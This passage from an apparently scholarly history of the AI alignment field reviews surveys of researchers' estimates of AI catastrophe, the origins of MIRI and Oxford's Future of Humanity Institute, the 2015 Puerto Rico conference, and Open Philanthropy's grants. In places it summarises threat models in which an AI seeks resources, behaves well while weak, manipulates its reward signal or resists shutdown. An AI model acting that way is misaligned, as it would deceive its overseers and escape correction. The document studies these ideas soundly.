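A few prominent people wrote most of the arguments in the technical disputes, and their colleagues may have held quite different views. Surveys and interviews are a better guide to what those colleagues believed. If the groups shared a concern but disputed the mechanism, surveys and interviews should show that most researchers thought an AI catastrophe reasonably likely but disagreed about how it would happen.

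### How likely was a catastrophe?

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely that outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, about 38%, and Bensinger published their answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021). The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for unintended behaviour, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

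Individual answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% and 96%. On unintended behaviour, the mean was 80% among respondents from MIRI, though only five people said they worked there, and about 21% among those from OpenAI. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of losing much of the future's value to unsolved technical problems above 10%. In 2021, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organizations answered his similar question with a figure above 10%, so even in these groups a large minority thought the risk was no higher than that.

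Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had put similar questions to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied (56%). The respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 23%, and the median was 10%. It is odd that these estimates were not higher than Bensinger's, because the survey's definition also covered deliberate misuse of AI.

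The difference may partly reflect who responded. People from MIRI made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. This can't fully explain the difference, since Bensinger still calculated a mean of 28% on unintended behaviour after excluding MIRI and the people who named no employer. He also noted that the other survey's list of answers had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low numbers seem more normal. Some of his own respondents knew that he was very worried and may have adjusted their answers upwards. A gap of ten or twenty percentage points between two such surveys is therefore weak evidence that the people in them believed different things.

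Estimates were still high and varied widely in February 2026, when 59 people attending a summit on existential risk agreed to publish their answers. Their median probability for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The organizers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers, but critics pointed out that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion. People who think the risk is negligible are also unlikely to attend such a meeting.

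Differences in timelines accounted for little of the disagreement about risk. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033, and those who expected it earlier tended to give higher estimates of risk. But the correlation was only −0.25, which means that timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### Which catastrophe?

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett mainly wanted to know what their respondents thought would go wrong. They asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all "other":

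- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's abrupt failure.
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence, as in Christiano's gradual failure.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans far worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Respondents as a group had no favourite among the five scenarios, whose medians were all between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other" was 20%. Individuals were more opinionated than these medians suggest. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each, which leaves at least 70% for the remaining three options. The typical respondent seems to have taken two or three explanations seriously and discounted the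 rest.

However, the respondents disagreed less than they would have if they had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different answer. That split would have put the average distance from the mean at about 28 percentage points, but it was between 9 and 18. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

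The first three scenarios are the ones in which an AI has the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. So a typical safety or governance researcher in 2020 thought that a catastrophe caused by AI was about as likely to come from wrong goals as from something alignment research was not mainly designed to prevent. About 69% of respondents had also lowered their estimate of the first scenario since entering the field, perhaps because they had come to think other dangers were more likely to happen first. The scenarios overlap, since a war could also involve AI systems seeking influence, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked readers to treat the results only as rough indications of what people found plausible.

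Interviews show more clearly how far apart the explanations were. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the story of a misaligned AI taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have held either view, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone.

One of the two who objected, Alex Turner, thought language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people meant by a request. He expected that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality, which worried her more, at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that could not follow social and legal rules would spread through banking and law until people stopped trusting those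 institutions, as depositors do in a bank run.

Some of these fears implied opposite remedies. Belrose wanted to speed up open-source AI so that a small elite would not control the technology, while another interviewee considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat. Several interviewees criticized MIRI, and nine thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments like Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, but McLean could not find anyone at MIRI who was available to interview. The sample therefore probably understates both support for those arguments and the range of disagreement.

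By 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards what people might do with AI. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The question was about changes to current spending, so someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already received enough.

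A smaller group under the alignment label was less concerned with whether humanity survives than with what would happen afterwards. *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026), from CaML, an organization that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, compared a panel of 14 researchers with voters on an EA forum. The panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5) that, at the margin, work on preventing vast amounts of suffering is more important than work on existential risk. The forum voters leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). About half of the panel worked on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, so the poll can't show how common their view was.

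### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Members of a movement can also be wrong about what they share. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking for their own views and for their predictions of how the community as a whole would answer.

Most respondents were keenest on interpretability and evaluations and least keen on theoretical work, and they correctly predicted that their colleagues felt the same way. They were much worse at predicting each other's beliefs about the future. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also expected the community to regard advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible aims, but most respondents disagreed.

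These results suggest that members of the coalition overestimated how alarmed and uncompromising their fellow members were. One possible reason is that people with extreme views write more, though AE Studio did not test this. The company recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so its sample probably leaves out researchers who had little to do with either community. Even these fairly committed respondents generally thought alignment research was not on track to solve the problem, and about two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development.

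### Researchers outside the coalition

Everyone in these samples had already chosen to work on the problem or read about it, so their worry is unsurprising. We need to compare them with other AI researchers to find out whether the concern set them apart.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers. He got 111 replies (10%), and 87 of those respondents reached the final third of the survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He found two clusters of belief. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are correlations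 between answers, so they don't show that everyone belonged to one cluster or the other.

The table gives average agreement with some of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
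| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups gave similar answers on whether AIs would try to preserve themselves, but differed widely on whether people could switch such systems off and whether the risks were exaggerated. The safety researchers' averages come from at most about ten people, most of them from a fellowship that Field was also on, so only the larger differences are informative.

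Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, which shows that agreeing the subject deserves concern commits someone to little.

Field suspected that much of the scepticism came from unfamiliarity. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument MIRI relied on that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources and protect itself. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, including one by Russell on alignment and a magazine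 article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only needed to hear the arguments.

Larger surveys found different levels of concern depending on the question. AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey in the summer of 2024 to which 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers were invited. About 7.6% started it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. When asked to name the one thing that worried them most, 10.6% of those who answered named malicious use, the most common answer, while 4.0% named alignment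 and control and 3.4% named existential risk.

These results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about the misuse of AI today. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities because they think it treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich also doubted that most respondents to such surveys had carefully analysed the risk. Asking respondents only for their greatest worry, meanwhile, leaves out their other concerns.

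Low response rates make all these figures uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that people who find the whole subject silly may not return a questionnaire about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a narrower objection, that unworried people quit its survey partway through. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, and the median would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out had been the least concerned. This answers the objection about dropouts well but doesn't account for people who never replied.

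### One belief or several?

People who gave the same probability could be worried about different events. One of Bensinger's respondents gave a 50% chance that AI systems would fail to do what people intended, but about 15% on a narrower reading of the question. Another counted nuclear war and climate change among the disasters that a big enough research effort might have prevented. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's definition of catastrophe included a future in which humanity survived but used AI so poorly that it fell permanently short of its potential. One reader complained that this definition combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little.

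"Disempowerment" was just as ambiguous in 2026. One person at the summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. These two might have given different probabilities of disempowerment while expecting much the same future.

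"Shared concern, disputed mechanism" is therefore a roughly accurate description of the coalition, but it leaves out some of the disagreement. Hardly anyone in these samples thought a catastrophe impossible, and researchers did disagree about what would cause one. They also disagreed about how probable it was, by a factor of almost fifty in Bensinger's survey, and about what would count as a catastrophe. They broadly shared the beliefs that AI might do enormous and irreversible harm and that the world was doing too little about it, but not a particular forecast.

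Researchers outside the coalition also believed AI might do such harm, if the typical AI researcher gave extinction or something comparable a 5% chance. The coalition differed from the rest of the field mainly in giving that possibility higher priority. People could share that priority whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%, and without having decided whether the danger was a scheming machine, a dictator or a war.

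## How did a concern raised by outsiders gain scientific standing?

Many AI researchers now take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, but in the early 2000s few people worked on it, and most of them had no standing in computer science. Eminent critics of the field seem to have joined the alignment movement late, whereas Frickel and Gross's first proposition implies that they should have helped to start it.

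*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the concern to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the eminent mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer, but no research movement followed for forty years. One case can't refute the proposition that complaints from eminent people are more likely to be taken up, but Wiener's eminence was evidently not enough.

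### The Singularity Institute

The group that did start a movement came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transform the human condition. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Yudkowsky posted his early work to transhumanist mailing lists. On 27 July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

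MIRI, as the institute has called itself since 2013, describes its original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It says Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI would be a problem. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the change of direction to 2005. Whichever date is right, the founders originally wanted AI research to reach its goal sooner and had no complaint about the goal itself.

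The institute reached its audience through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and through Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to LessWrong. It depended on a small group of private donors. Campos and Schiff mention the criticism that only a minority of the people at MIRI and its Oxford counterpart had a background in technical AI research.

The group had some influence despite its low scientific standing. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Both founders later helped organize the conference that brought the concern into the mainstream.

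### Oxford and *Superintelligence*

The concern first gained a base at a university in 2005, when Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, recounts that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million that year, and that a small part of it paid for the institute. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* attributes this luck to Bostrom already having a post in the philosophy faculty.

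To work under Oxford's name, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had to compromise on what it studied. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders preferred topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI's had none of these. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, the institute produced 40 journal papers in less than two years, some of them on less relevant subjects that brought in funding.

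FHI had close ties to the outsiders. LessWrong grew out of FHI's group blog, Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book. Participants at an FHI conference in January 2011, where Hassabis gave a talk, read an early manuscript. FHI then hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, before the book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

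Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. Like MIRI, he expected most goals to lead it to seek resources and resist correction, perhaps after behaving well while it was weak. If it improved quickly, it might get far enough ahead of everyone else to decide the world's future alone. Bostrom examined many ways to confine such a system or give it better goals, and found serious problems with them.

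Campos and Schiff say Bostrom's book drew largely on ideas that had emerged from people at MIRI and FHI. The book was new in that an Oxford professor treated those ideas systematically, and it became a bestseller. Bostrom also accepted more of the founders' technical outlook than most later allies did. By Campos and Schiff's account, both institutes thought alignment was extremely difficult and expected AI progress to accelerate sharply at some point. But Bostrom was a philosopher, so computer scientists who thought these ideas were science fiction had little reason to defer to him.

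### Stuart Russell

Russell was much harder to dismiss because he had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. He gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in September 2013. In the spring of 2014, before *Superintelligence* appeared, he joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in a newspaper article warning against complacency about superintelligent machines, so his concern can't have started with the book.

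He is the first person in this history to clearly fit the proposition, because he was a leading AI researcher who objected to his own field's habit of building machines with fixed objectives.

Russell had proposed inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for doing so. Value learning therefore had roots in academic computer science that predated the Singularity Institute. Russell shared the institute's founders' worry about machines that resist correction, but he did not adopt agent foundations as the remedy.

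### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organization founded in 2014, brought these groups together in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It excluded journalists and forbade participants to repeat each other's remarks without permission. The organizing committee included Russell, Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired an earlier panel on AI's long-term future.

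The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* contains biographies of 77 participants. They included the presidents of two of AI's main professional bodies, Thomas Dietterich and Francesca Rossi; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Ilya Sutskever, then at Google; and Elon Musk. Five worked at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Christiano attended as a doctoral student.

The founders' main worry took up a limited part of the programme, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) reproduces. One three-hour session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered what would happen if AI rapidly improved itself. Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. Other sessions covered AI's economic effects, the law and ethics of autonomous systems, and how and when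 people might create human-level AI.

Tallinn, already a donor to both MIRI and FHI, also helped pay for the conference. Frickel and Gross expected eminent people to lead a movement, but here a supporter of the outsiders used his money to bring the eminent people together. Muehlhauser, who had quoted the first proposition to Frickel five months earlier, also attended. However, MIRI did not organize the event, and there is no sign that the theory influenced the guest list.

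### What the signatories agreed to

The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has more than 8,000 signatures. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of deep learning who are not on the list of participants, signed it, as did Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", an open letter, recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Its only criticism of the field is the mild one that researchers had concentrated on techniques that were neutral as to their use.

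An accompanying document of the same name, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), gives the details. It begins with jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. It then divides the technical work into four problems, each with a near-term and a long-term version.

| Problem | Near-term version | Long-term version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving that a self-driving car satisfies formal safety constraints | Proving that a system will stay reliable after it rewrites itself |
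| Validity: was the specification right? | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to collect as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt and collects it again | A very capable system manipulates its own reward signal |
| Security: can outsiders manipulate it? | Defending AI systems against cyberattacks | Containing a system that might itself be the attacker |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Designing a system that will not resist shutdown |

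This arrangement made the founders' fears look like harder cases of familiar engineering problems, and someone who cared only about the middle column could sign in good conscience.

The case for long-term research also required little agreement. Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of building AI that surpassed people at most cognitive tasks need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment, just as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. They even quoted the "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion that the panel led by Horvitz and Selman had reported in 2009. They suggested both MIRI's work on embedded agents and Russell's work on inferring preferences as research topics, without ranking them, and said that new research could "extend or critique" MIRI's approach.

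Many signatories did not share the founders' fears. Horvitz told the BBC later that month that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, who also signed, polled fellows of AI's main scientific society in 2016 and found that over 90% of the 80 respondents thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. He presented this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

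### The money that followed

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) announced on 15 January that Musk was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quotes him giving a reason that fits the theory well: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He may have overstated the researchers' influence on him. He was already an adviser to CSER and had just spoken in the session on an intelligence explosion, so he was probably worried before they signed anything. Their support may have mattered more to his choice of whom to fund.

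The Future of Life Institute invited grant proposals and received nearly 300. Musk's gift provided about $6 million for this first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good projects would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy regarded this as the first grant programme explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

The money went to 37 projects. Three were about learning what people want from their behaviour, and another, led by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, was about aligning superintelligent systems. Others dealt with AI that explains its decisions, AI's economic effects and human control of weapons. FHI and CSER received about £1 million for a joint programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety because it thought nobody could yet know which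 directions would matter. It also noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented, perhaps partly because some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn.

So the people distributing the money did not treat the letter as an endorsement of MIRI's agenda, or of anyone else's. Journalists, however, took support for some useful research as agreement that disaster was a serious prospect. Fortune (2015) described the grants as rewards for researchers "working to prevent calamities caused by artificial intelligence", a description that does not fit the grant for a study of AI's effect on the economy.

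### Hinton and Bengio

In 2023 two of the signatories, Hinton and Bengio, endorsed the founders' central fear. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer believed that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Bengio published an essay the same month on how AI systems might go rogue. Both also signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

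Recent language models had done much to change the minds of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton argued from his knowledge of neural networks that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people can't do. He also accepted a version of the founders' argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek control. But he offered no research agenda and said he didn't know how to solve the problem. Bengio developed an agenda for AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it.

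The two men became the most eminent supporters of the MIRI founders' concern about AI risk, but neither took up agent foundations. By then the founders had largely lost hope in their own technical approach, and MIRI was hardly encouraging others to pursue it. Its leaders had become pessimistic about their research directions in 2020, and in 2023 the institute moved much of its effort to public communication.

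Hinton and Bengio could not settle the matter by authority, because LeCun had shared the Turing Award with them and disagreed. But their support greatly raised the standing of the concern, since the risk of extinction went from being ignored to being a subject on which the field's most distinguished researchers openly disagreed.

### Does the proposition hold?

The proposition fails as an account of how alignment research emerged. The Singularity Institute had worked on the problem for about a decade before Russell took it up publicly, and by 2014 there were two research institutes, a committed group of donors and a large online community. Saying that the movement began only when AI researchers joined it would make the proposition true by definition, because it would exclude all earlier activity by outsiders.

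Frickel and Gross argue that newcomers to a field can also supply the grievance, which is closer to what happened with AI risk. The AI case still doesn't fit well, because the urban studies scholars in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* had entered the discipline, while Yudkowsky and most of his early readers stayed outside AI research.

The proposition better explains growth from 2014 onwards. The first grant programme for academics came within months of the letter, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015. But AI was also improving quickly. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the same progress could have alarmed professors and donors independently. The influence of eminent supporters is even harder to separate from that of AI progress in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio spoke out a few months after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI credits ChatGPT with starting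 the wider discussion of extinction. Musk's remark is the most direct evidence that eminent supporters brought in money that would not have come anyway, though he also had his own reasons to give.

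## Who paid for the rival agendas, and where did their members meet?

From 2015, most of the rival alignment groups could apply to the same donor, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). It mainly distributed the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded agent foundations research at MIRI and value learning research at Russell's centre in Berkeley. In 2017 it gave a $30 million grant to OpenAI, where Christiano was then working on human feedback. Mechanistic interpretability researchers depended less on Open Philanthropy because many of them, including Olah, drew salaries from AI companies.

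Frickel and Gross's second proposition concerns resources, such as this money, and their third concerns the places where a movement meets possible recruits. If the groups shared both, they look more like one movement than several. But they may then have stayed together only because they had the same funder.

### Why one donor funded groups that disagreed

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. By this he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His rough impression was that it would probably not cause a disastrous accident, because people would take precautions, but the possible harm was so great that even a small chance of preventing it seemed worth paying for. He also knew of no other private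 donor on a similar scale, since Elon Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI.

Karnofsky listed technical problems that people could already study, including learning values from behaviour, stopping AI agents from seizing control of their own reward signals, making machine learning systems easier to understand, and working out in theory what properties a powerful AI should have. He added several problems from Christiano's blog posts. The list included something from each of the main agendas, and he did not rank them.

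The foundation's general approach made it easier to support rivals. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it was willing to back projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if success would do enough good. It compared spending $1 million to prevent 500 early deaths with certainty and spending the same amount for a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the foundation considered them equally promising.

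A donor who reasons like this can fund two groups whose assumptions contradict each other. When one agenda can succeed only if today's machine learning methods can be made safe, and another only if they can't, at least one grant will be wasted. Both may still be worth making if the donor doesn't know which assumption is right. Coefficient Giving still describes its approach in much the same way, and expects a few grants to do far more good than the rest.

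The essay also said that the foundation would not insist on strong evidence or defer to conventional expert opinion. The foundation would worry if no expert agreed with it, but it was prepared to take sides when experts disagreed. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that the foundation's process gave "major weight" to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. An alignment group therefore had to persuade only a few people at Open Philanthropy, rather than most computer scientists, that it might be right.

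### The grants to MIRI

The clearest example is a $500,000 grant to MIRI, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates to August 2016. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work, and MIRI chose four papers and one unpublished result. All but one of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has not had time to prove or disprove.

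Four technical advisers (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt) and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. Two of the people judging agent foundations were therefore the leading figures in rival agendas. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by MIRI's newer staff, partly because Christiano might have collaborated on the older work. Daniel Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy from FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

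The verdict was unfavourable. Most reviewers thought the work took technical skill but were not impressed by it, although one said of the paper under review that few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what a clever graduate student might produce alone in one to three years. They doubted that making advanced AI safe required solving the problems MIRI was working on. They also agreed that the work was least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within two decades, the scenario most people in the field are now preparing for.

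MIRI had predicted this reaction. It told Open Philanthropy that, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its researchers. The prediction was correct, but MIRI's critics would have made the same one, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

Open Philanthropy paid anyway, mainly because it distrusted its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the problem when hardly anyone else did, and few people had the right background to judge its work. Christiano, whose own agenda assumed that MIRI was wrong about existing methods, was the most hopeful adviser. Staff also wanted a wider range of approaches in the field, including research into how standard methods could fail. They credited MIRI for writing about the alignment problem as early as 2001 and for the time it had put into the review.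 MIRI had also recently started a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which might turn out better.

The foundation had considered sums from nothing up to $1.5 million a year. It settled on about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, to show that it valued MIRI without fully endorsing it. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest so far and hoped to double its research team with help from other donors.

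Open Philanthropy said it would probably stop supporting MIRI within two or three years unless there was a stronger case for the research. Fourteen months later it increased its support. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very favourable review of logical induction, a result MIRI had not yet published when the foundation first assessed its work. Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

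The favourable review came from one machine learning researcher, whom the foundation did not name. Its advisers' views as a whole still left the foundation sceptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

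Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500, awarded in February 2019 for two years. This time a Committee for Effective Altruism Support handled the grant, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic arguments on each side much as before. MIRI planned to spend some of the money on a summer fellowship, workshops and internships. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records an earlier grant of $150,000, received in June 2018, for stipends to programmers who wanted to move into AI safety. The four grants brought the foundation's spending to about $7 million on a group whose research it doubted, and some of that money helped the group recruit.

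### How much money was there?

The 2026 genealogy of AI safety, the source of the earlier claim that government funding had overtaken philanthropy, is a useful starting point for the whole field. It draws on a table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organizations. For each entry, the compiler listed a year, a source and how confident they were in it. The compiler also estimated scientific attention to 23 research directions by searching a preprint server for related keywords.

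The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much was recorded rather than how much happened. Recent years were searched in far more detail than 2005 to 2015. For example, the dataset lists a record 24 new organizations in 2024, but some of the increase may come from the more thorough search.

Its grant figures are more informative, though they mix different kinds of money. They cover 79 entries worth about $764 million.

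| Source of grants | Total recorded, 2005 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $177 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $19 million |
| Other philanthropic donors | $76 million |
| Governments | $339 million |
| AI companies' joint safety fund | $9 million |

The first figure is too low, because it includes only individual grants that the compiler found. Adding up the foundation's annual totals for AI safety gives about $304 million. The second is probably too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, also supports work on other risks, and the compiler seems to have counted all of the fund's annual giving. Some of the government entries are announced multi-year budgets, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years. The table leaves out about $268 million that investors put into safety companies.

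Some of the dataset's early numbers are easy to confirm. Its figure for Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety in 2015, $1.19 million, matches the foundation's contribution that year to the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. The dataset shows spending of $43.2 million in 2017, most of it for the OpenAI grant, and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021.

The later numbers depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. For 2024, the dataset lists about $28 million for technical safety and notes that the foundation itself has put the figure at about $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year, but includes security and field-building (training, recruitment and support for new organizations). By that broader definition, the foundation committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than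 $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, counted a little over $205 million in grants between January 2024 and the foundation's name change, while the foundation's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. A commitment can come well before a published grant, which may explain much of the difference.

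One foundation's commitments in 2025 were larger than all the government money in the dataset. Governments may have overtaken philanthropy in 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for its new institute, but they do not seem to have stayed ahead. The dataset may have missed some public spending.

Coefficient Giving now depends less on a single donor, Good Ventures. Money from other donors more than doubled in 2025, and the foundation directed over $1 billion to all its causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It changed its name partly to reflect this shift. But an alignment group still deals with many of the same staff, whichever donor the money comes from.

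### The FTX collapse

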